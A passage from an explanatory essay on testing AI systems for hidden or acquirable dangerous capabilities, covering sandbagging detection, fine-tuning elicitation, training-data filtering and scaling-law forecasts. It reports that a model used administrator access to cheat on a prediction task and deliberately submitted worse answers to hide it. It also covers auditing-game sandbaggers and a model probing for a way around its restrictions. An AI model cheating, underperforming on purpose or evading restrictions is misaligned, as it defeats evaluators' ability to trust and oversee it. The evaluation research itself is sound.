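Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers remove it by training the model on examples from the test itself. Removing it is often enough for a decision about access. If a model scores 40% before this training and 75% after, the developers should plan for 75%, whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the question format. They would still want to know which it was, because deliberate sandbagging is a reason to distrust the model's behaviour elsewhere.

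### The check on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic looked for sandbagging when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and did not release to the public. The company took 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous capabilities. Of these, 597 came from biology tests on a version without the usual safeguards, and 403 from tests of the final model in other areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or unhelpfulness, and a researcher read every one that scored above a low threshold.

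That left 20 transcripts, all from AI research tasks. Most had other explanations. In four, the model found a way to cheat but decided against it and accepted a worse score. In five, it submitted its answer and only then refused to take part.

Anthropic judged that one of the 20 showed genuine sandbagging-related behaviour. The model had used administrator access to find the answers to a prediction task. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but it chose less accurate ones because near-perfect results might look suspicious. Its written reasoning suggests that it wanted to hide the cheating rather than seem less capable. Anthropic still found this concerning and had not seen the pattern in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

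The figure of one case in 1,000 counts only sandbagging that a reader could see, and the auditors read Cedar's answers for days without seeing any. Taylor and colleagues think that current models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they can't give strong assurances. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of sandbagging remained in a related set of tests, on whether the model could evade monitoring, because it did not fine-tune the model on those tasks.

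### Looking inside the model

If a model's answers look innocent, testers can examine the activity inside the network. The auditors in the UK game built probes for deception by recording each model's activity while it played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, which made them arguably the best method in the first phase. But the auditors didn't trust the readings enough to act on them.

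They had some reason not to, since the probes also reacted to double negatives in answers from Baobab, which was harmless, and did not work on Oak. The rules also barred the other team from training its models specifically to fool probes, so these methods may work less well against a determined developer than they did in the game.

The researchers tried three more methods after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Probes trained to recognise sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes disrupts the hiding and raises the model's score. The best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where they weren't. That gap is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. The researchers also broke the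 models' internal activity down into features that people can interpret, and found some suspicious ones, including one for acknowledging possibly incorrect information. But the original, harmless model that Cedar and Oak came from had a prominent feature for refusing tasks, which auditors could have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

Testers can also change a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave in a test as it did with real users. With this method, testers don't have to make the test look perfectly realistic, but they need access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models often lack.

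Looking inside models has become more urgent because they can do more without writing down their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, has moved from trying to explain them completely to safety work that should be useful sooner. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK game suggests that a worrying signal from inside a model is a good reason to investigate further, but that finding no such signal does little to show that a low score can be trusted.

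### Applying these checks to a new design

In the password experiments and the auditing game, the researchers themselves had planted the hidden abilities in language models. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own, because that model might resist. But a model that has to work out when and how to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, while Cedar only had to follow its training. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and the whole study involved ten models and one team of auditors. This sample is too small to estimate how often these methods would fail on other language models, let alone on a new design.

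Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether it matters how a model learns to hide its capabilities. They trained very small networks on a toy task and compared networks that had learned to hide their capabilities from the start with others that had learned it through later fine-tuning. Those that had learned it from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. They still needed few demonstrations, which is encouraging, but the task was very simple.

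The most successful method also needs a correct demonstration, which the auditors took from a stronger Claude model. A developer testing the most capable system yet built has no stronger model to take one from, and in open-ended research even experts may not be able to write one. Reinforcement learning needs only a reliable way to grade answers, but it can't reward good answers that the system never gives.

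Testers must also know how to train the system well. The auditors followed a recipe from earlier research, training each language model repeatedly on one example and keeping the version that scored highest. With an unfamiliar learning algorithm, testers might choose bad settings, see no improvement, and be unable to tell whether the system lacks the ability. They would also have no trusted relative of the system to compare it with, and the auditors reached the wrong conclusion about Yew even with one. The auditors' method of building probes might also fail, because it involves telling a model to pretend to be dishonest and works only if the model understands the instruction.

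Some new designs may be less likely to sandbag, at least at first. Heidari and colleagues found that two of their models could distinguish tests from real use before any fine-tuning, so the models had probably learned this from their training text. A system that learns by acting in simulated worlds, and has never read about AI testing, may have no concept of a test. Developers couldn't count on this for long if the system later learned from human text.

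Developers could test their checks by hiding an ability in a copy of the system and asking a separate team to recover it. If the team fails, a low score on a capability test should count for little as evidence that the new design lacks that capability. Success would be more limited evidence, because it would show only that the team can recover abilities hidden in ways the developers already know.

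## Training the system further to see what it could gain

Further training can uncover an ability that a system has been hiding, or give it one it never had. The most direct test of what a system could gain is to have a team try to make it as good as possible at something dangerous, such as hacking. The developers give the team a copy of the system and a budget of data, computing power, tools and time. The team works in a sealed environment, with no access to the internet or outsiders, and then repeats the earlier capability tests. As when they check for sandbagging, the developers should plan for the higher of the scores from before and after the training.

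The testers' training budget should match what other people could spend on training the system later. If a company keeps the model's weights private, those people are mainly its own engineers, customers it allows to fine-tune the model, and anyone who steals the weights. If it publishes the weights, they include anyone with a computer, as well as some governments. This test doesn't cover a system that keeps learning during use, which needs no training team.

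A little notation shows what the result proves. Let *A*(*b*, *m*) be the score a system reaches when someone spends budget *b* on training it with method *m*. Its acquirable capability at that budget is

max over all methods *m* of *A*(*b*, *m*)

The team can try only a few methods, so its best score is a lower bound on this maximum, unless luck or cheating inflated the score. A success proves that the system can gain the ability on the team's budget. A failure suggests that other people with the same budget, data and methods would fail too, but it is weak evidence that someone would fail with ten times the money, or with the same money and a technique that researchers publish next year.

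The team should also report how the score changed during training. If it stopped rising halfway through, more of the same training probably wouldn't help much. If it was still rising when the money ran out, the final score mostly reflects the size of the budget.

### Measuring gains in training computation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements that people make after a model's original training. Ten extra points might be easy to gain on one test and nearly impossible on another, so raw scores are hard to compare. The unit is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to produce the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

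1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new score, *p*\*.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training computation that a model without the improvement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, *C*′/*C*.

In an older example, from 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether a solution to a math word problem was correct. They called this model a verifier. The original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose which one to submit. With this help, a model with about 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had no verifier.

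Both models had trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the difference in training computation came from their size. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model used about 26 times as much computation. Because it still performed worse, the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

Training the verifier took very little compute. The training data contained 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution. That is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in the original training. But each answer then took about 200 times as much compute, because the system had to write and rate 100 solutions. A test team therefore needs to set aside compute for running the improved system as well as for training it.

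Davidson and colleagues used published results to make similar estimates for other improvements. The gains below come from tests on which each improvement worked well, and several gains were much smaller on other tests.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | The same |
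| Learning to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | The same |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running the model in a program that lets it test its code and try again | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

The individual numbers are rough. The figure for the calculator and search engine compares models from different families, so some of the difference may not come from the tools. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best. A gain can also be large because extra training computation barely helps on a task, which makes *C*′ enormous. For one mathematics test, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues thought implausible.

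The measure also fails when a model can't do a task at all without a tool, a case that matters a lot for decisions about access. No amount of training computation would let the model match its performance with the tool, so the ratio has no meaning. Davidson and colleagues mention a GPT-4 agent that researchers connected to laboratory equipment to carry out chemical experiments. A language model alone can't move a liquid from one tube to another, however long its developers train it. Testers have to connect such a system to realistic equipment, or a simulation of it, and observe what it does.

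Still, these estimates suggest that people can improve a finished model cheaply. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and the extra training for most of these improvements cost less than 1% of the original training. At that rate, someone could add a capability to a GPT-4-sized model for under $500,000, and sometimes for a few thousand dollars. They recommend testing models with the best improvements available and treating the results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

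Later progress supports this advice. Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training computation OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On three science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using on the order of ten times as much training computation. An outside team testing GPT-4o when it came out would have missed this gain, even if it had spent its whole budget well, because it didn't yet have the training method.

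### OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from training it further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They left out AI self-improvement, a third area that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

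OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing harmful requests and others to be good at biology or hacking. The researchers then compared these versions with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

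In biology, the extra training raised the model's scores substantially on many tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and used a web browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 on one by a single point and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though usually by a small margin.

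The training made almost no difference on cybersecurity tasks. The model had never refused them, and browsing rarely helped it. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and remained below o3's. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, and fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a little, but not much, to the biological capabilities that anyone could download.

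This is a good example of the test because the attackers had better methods than almost any real attacker would have had. But even a team this strong can fall short, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and had gaps. For example, it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

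I would add the reasons for the model's failures at hacking to that list.

Wallace and colleagues found that the model they tested mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, or gave up too early on promising approaches. Later training can fix these weaknesses in general agent skills. The OpenAI model that posted its contest entry to GitHub in 2026 had spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions.

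The comparison with o3 also left little room for error in biology. OpenAI had already decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in that area, so its best systems were close to the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues point out a further drawback of comparing a release with models that people can already download. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk becomes high.

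### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to make dangerous capabilities harder to add through later training by removing dangerous material from the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. They used questions about related but fairly harmless biology to measure what the models knew.

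The filtered models kept their general abilities, but they did no better than chance on the biology questions when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

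That result is strong compared with earlier safeguards, which people could often undo within a few hundred rounds, but modest compared with what a determined attacker could spend. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running it for longer would cost little. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since creating the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost other researchers more than $200,000. They also say their attacks give only a lower bound on how badly the safeguard could fail.

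O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did much better with the summary, and answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, stopped models from using the supplied text. But no safeguard the researchers tried worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

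A model trained on filtered data could fail every biology test in a sealed environment and then pass many of them once it gets a browser, with no change to its weights, because a web search puts the missing text into its prompt. Testers can check for this without connecting the model to the internet by copying relevant documents into the sealed environment and repeating the tests.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, so the model might add little. That is a fair point about an expert, who can understand a virology paper alone, but it is less reassuring about a novice who needs the paper explained, or an agent that acts on what it reads without a person involved. Supplying knowledge through documents can also be useful, because a company that keeps its model's weights private could give trusted users a version with access to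 a library of sensitive documents and withhold the library from everyone else.

### How quickly a model relearns

Two studies used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. These figures are like compute-equivalent gain in reverse, and they grew with model size.

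But even when the initial loss is large, a little training can restore the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters and then fine-tuned it on medical papers. It needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The original training had used about 20 billion tokens, around 200,000 times as much text. A filtered model one-ninth the size needed about 130,000 tokens, so the larger one was no harder to repair.

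Glarou and Jaggi had more success when they also trained the model to get worse at medical text at regular intervals during its original training. The larger model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, some 20 times as many, though that is still a tiny amount of text.

The choice of measure probably explains part of the gap between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, though the models, filters and subjects also differed. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer a question about a particular virus. Testers who want to know whether a dangerous ability has come back should therefore measure performance on the dangerous task, or something close to it.

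Filtering may be even less effective when the ability depends more on general skill than on particular facts. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

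The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. A model that can read unfamiliar code and work out why it fails can use much of the same skill to break it, and Moonshot couldn't remove that skill without ruining the product.

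Size may matter too. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters, which makes it more than 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has shown that results from such small models carry over to models of that size. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the same reduction.

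### When nobody knows how to train the system

OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss with methods the company had developed over years of work on similar models. A team testing a new design lacks that experience. As in the search for hidden abilities, it may see no improvement only because it trained the system badly.

How much a failure proves therefore depends on how good the team is at training the design. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone could train a new design to hack within a certain budget. If the test team would find a successful method 90% of the time when one exists, its failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If the team would find one only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. The team can't directly measure how often it would find a method that exists, but it has good reason to expect a low rate for a design that people have been training for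 only a few months.

Programmers built today's agent software around models that read and write text. A system that works differently may need a different kind of browser or workspace too before testers can see what it can do. A team could also reject a method because it failed on a small prototype, even though it would work on the full system. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of one model struggled to learn to use tools that helped larger versions.

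Filtering may also protect less well against a design that learns efficiently. Rathi and Radford warn that such a model might learn from a few documents that a filter missed. Developers often pursue new designs to get more ability from less data, and a design that succeeds would also need less dangerous data to become dangerous.

Developers can make a failure to train the system to gain a dangerous ability more informative by having several teams try without sharing methods, including the design's inventors, who know its quirks. They should also repeat the test when someone finds a better way to train or equip the system, even if its weights haven't changed. If one team succeeds, that is enough to show that the system can gain the ability, regardless of the team's skill.

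## Predicting a full-scale system from small versions

Developers can train a finished system further to see what abilities it could gain, but by then they have already built it and, if it is dangerous, have to guard it. They can get an earlier warning by training small versions of the design, which cost much less and are usually weaker, and estimating from those how a full-size version would perform. For a language model, they forecast how well the large model will predict text, then estimate what a model that good at prediction could do, such as break into a network. The estimates of abilities are much less reliable than the forecasts of text prediction, which have often been accurate.

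### From computation to loss

Researchers call a model's average error in predicting text its loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, records the probability it gives "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these numbers over every token in a text, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69 on that token, while one that gives it a 90% chance scores 0.11.

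In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a regular curve as developers use more computation, as long as they increase the size of the model and the amount of data together. The curve is a power law:

L = aC^(−b)

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training computation, counted in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. On a plot of loss against computation with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and *b* is its steepness. The developers fit this line to small training runs to estimate the constants *a* and *b*, then extend it to the size they plan to build.

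Suppose that the largest small version uses 10²⁰ operations and has a loss of 2.4, and that the full system will use 10²⁵ operations, 100,000 times as many. If *b* is 0.05, roughly the value in the 2020 paper, the loss will fall to 1.35, or 56% of the small version's loss. If *b* is 0.06, it will fall to 1.20, or 50%. The small version typically assigns the right token a probability of 9%, and the full system would assign it either 26% or 30%.

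With *b* at 0.05, the developers would need another tenfold increase in computation to get from 1.35 to 1.20. So if they estimate *b* as 0.05 and it is really 0.06, their system will predict text as well as one they expected to need ten times as much computation. An error of 0.01 is easy to make when the small runs are noisy. Researchers also often add a constant to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly, and they can get its value wrong too.

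The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI was extrapolating for a kind of model it had been building for years, and the small models used the same methods as the large one.

### Why abilities can seem to jump

A dangerous task usually takes several steps, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If an attack has ten independent steps that must all succeed, the chance of completing it is the reliability per step raised to the tenth power.

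| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If testers give a model with 50% reliability per step 20 attempts at the attack, they will almost certainly see 20 failures, and they may conclude that the attack is far beyond the model's abilities. A later model with 95% reliability per step completes the attack more than half the time. Testers could have predicted this improvement if they had recorded how many steps each model got right. Real attacks don't follow this pattern exactly, because an agent can retry a failed step and one very hard step can keep the success rate near zero.

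Researchers have argued about how many jumps in ability are of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of smaller sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

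Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring causes many of these jumps. An arithmetic test that gives no credit unless every digit is correct is like the ten-step attack. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers by how close they were to the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved just two scoring methods, both of which gave little or no credit for partly correct answers.

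This explains many of the jumps well, but it is less comforting for a decision about access than the paper's title suggests, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. A slight improvement might take a program from doing no damage, because it can't quite break into a hospital's network, to shutting the hospital down. Schaeffer and colleagues also found their smooth curves after the large models existed. A developer making a forecast has to choose the partial measure beforehand and know how progress on it turns into completed attacks.

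### Forecasting an ability before it appears

OpenAI forecast one ability of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. It predicted fairly well GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of short programming problems. The smaller models could already solve some of these problems, so OpenAI had a trend to extend.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when an ability would appear, using only models that did no better than guessing at the task. They fine-tuned these models on examples of the task, which makes the ability show up in smaller models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it shows up in still smaller models. They measured how the model size needed for the ability changed with the number of examples, then used the pattern to estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability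 without fine-tuning.

On four standard language and mathematics tests, this method sometimes predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That is useful for a developer who enlarges its models in modest steps, as Barnes wanted, but it doesn't support a forecast across a 100,000-fold increase. The method also needs examples of the task, and testers may not have any for a dangerous ability that nobody has seen a model use.

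Developers can instead predict loss, which is possible across much larger differences in scale, and look up which abilities earlier models had at that loss. But the relationship between loss and abilities has not stayed the same for long. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it further, now largely through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan led the 2020 research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

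Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would have put o3 at about the same level as GPT-4o.

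In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how quickly the relationship between loss and capability changes. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by about 6.9 points a year. That is roughly half (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

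A table matching losses to abilities goes out of date, as test results do. A developer could correct for average drift, for instance by adding seven points a year to an index score. But that score averages many tests, and a developer deciding about internet access needs to know about hacking in particular. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That seems right, apart from a few narrow cases like OpenAI's predictions about programming problems.

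### A trend that broke within one company

Yudkowsky was commenting on evidence from OpenAI. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss measurements going back to GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep such measurements secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

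Two days later, METR fitted a trend to the data, which covered 13 models tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years did at the old one. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend in January would have badly underestimated the models OpenAI trained by November.

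The size of the change is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten times as fast, depending on how it fits the line, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits it has little unseen data. Ord also points out that newer models train more on code, which would help them on a sample of code. Ivanov's results are evidence against the code explanation, because his conclusions barely changed when he measured loss on web pages instead.

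The break may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the break may not have surprised people inside the company, but outsiders could not have predicted it from data on past models alone.

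None of this refutes the power law, because METR's line shows loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published. But the law does make the speed-up harder to explain by ordinary growth, because if a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year and changes nothing else, loss falls slightly less each year. A sevenfold acceleration means that OpenAI increased its computation much faster than before, improved its training methods, or both. Small runs with the new methods might have revealed the improvement in advance, which is a good reason to forecast from them instead of from a company's previous products.

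The models' abilities and their loss improved at different times. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Techkoll reports that when loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a corresponding change in trend.

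Researchers at METR tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of written reasoning. A company can improve that skill, and so raise test scores, while loss stays almost flat. Someone tracking only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024, and test scores alone would not have revealed whatever changed in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary of the field that it is hard to predict whether capabilities will keep improving at their recent pace.

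### Small versions of a new design

Those breaks happened among language models from companies with years of data. With a new design, developers can't assume that the old values of *a* and *b* apply, or even that the curve has the same shape. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes this point with a chart from the 2020 scaling paper, in which transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, follow a different curve from LSTMs, an older kind of network. The 2020 paper found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers, but stopped benefiting from more context after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers continued to improve.

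Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Such a model might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A team that measured the advantage at the smaller size and assumed it was fixed would greatly underestimate the larger model.

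*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) describes a case in which tests on small models understated how much a new design would help at larger scale. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a series of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. By extrapolating that growth and adding estimates from other research, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

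A new design can do worse than the old one at small sizes but better at large ones. Suppose that at 10¹⁸ operations the old design has a loss of 3.0 and the new one 3.3, but that *b* is 0.05 for the old design and 0.06 for the new one. The new design will do worse in every experiment up to about 10²² operations. At 10²⁶ its loss will be about 9% lower, and the old design would need nearly six times as much computation to match it. Developers who compare the two only at the smallest size would see no reason to test the new one for danger, but if they train it at several sizes, they can see that its loss falls faster as computation increases.

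Training data can also move the curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. These figures come from runs of 10¹⁹ operations and fairly easy tests, so they could understate the benefit of recipe changes that matter mostly at larger sizes. Still, they show that developers should train their small versions on the same kind of data as the full system, or they may extend the wrong curve.

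Even if developers could forecast a new design's loss perfectly, they would have no record of which abilities come with which loss. A design that learns by acting in simulated worlds instead of predicting text may not have a comparable loss. Developers could use its average reward instead, but a high reward in one set of simulated worlds wouldn't show what the system could do with a real computer network.

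Developers can test how accurate their forecasts are before relying on them. If they have trained versions at five sizes, they can fit the curve to the smallest four, write down predictions for the fifth, including its scores on partial steps of dangerous tasks, and compare them with the results. A large error would be a reason to make smaller increases in size and leave a wider safety margin. Accurate predictions would support one more increase by a similar factor. They would be weak evidence about a system 100,000 times larger, because a short range of sizes may not reveal that a design improves more steeply with scale or that a larger version will be able to complete a ten-step task.

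### Laws that count computation

Lawmakers have used the link between computation and ability to decide which developers must take extra precautions. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models above the same threshold.

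Computation has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. It is a single number that an inspector can check against records of chips and electricity, and a company can't lower it by teaching a model to do badly on a test. A computation threshold also spares small developers from rules meant for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model.

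The weakness of these thresholds is that the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, four years of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of 64, so a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ and fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The rate is only an average, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress has been much slower for small models.

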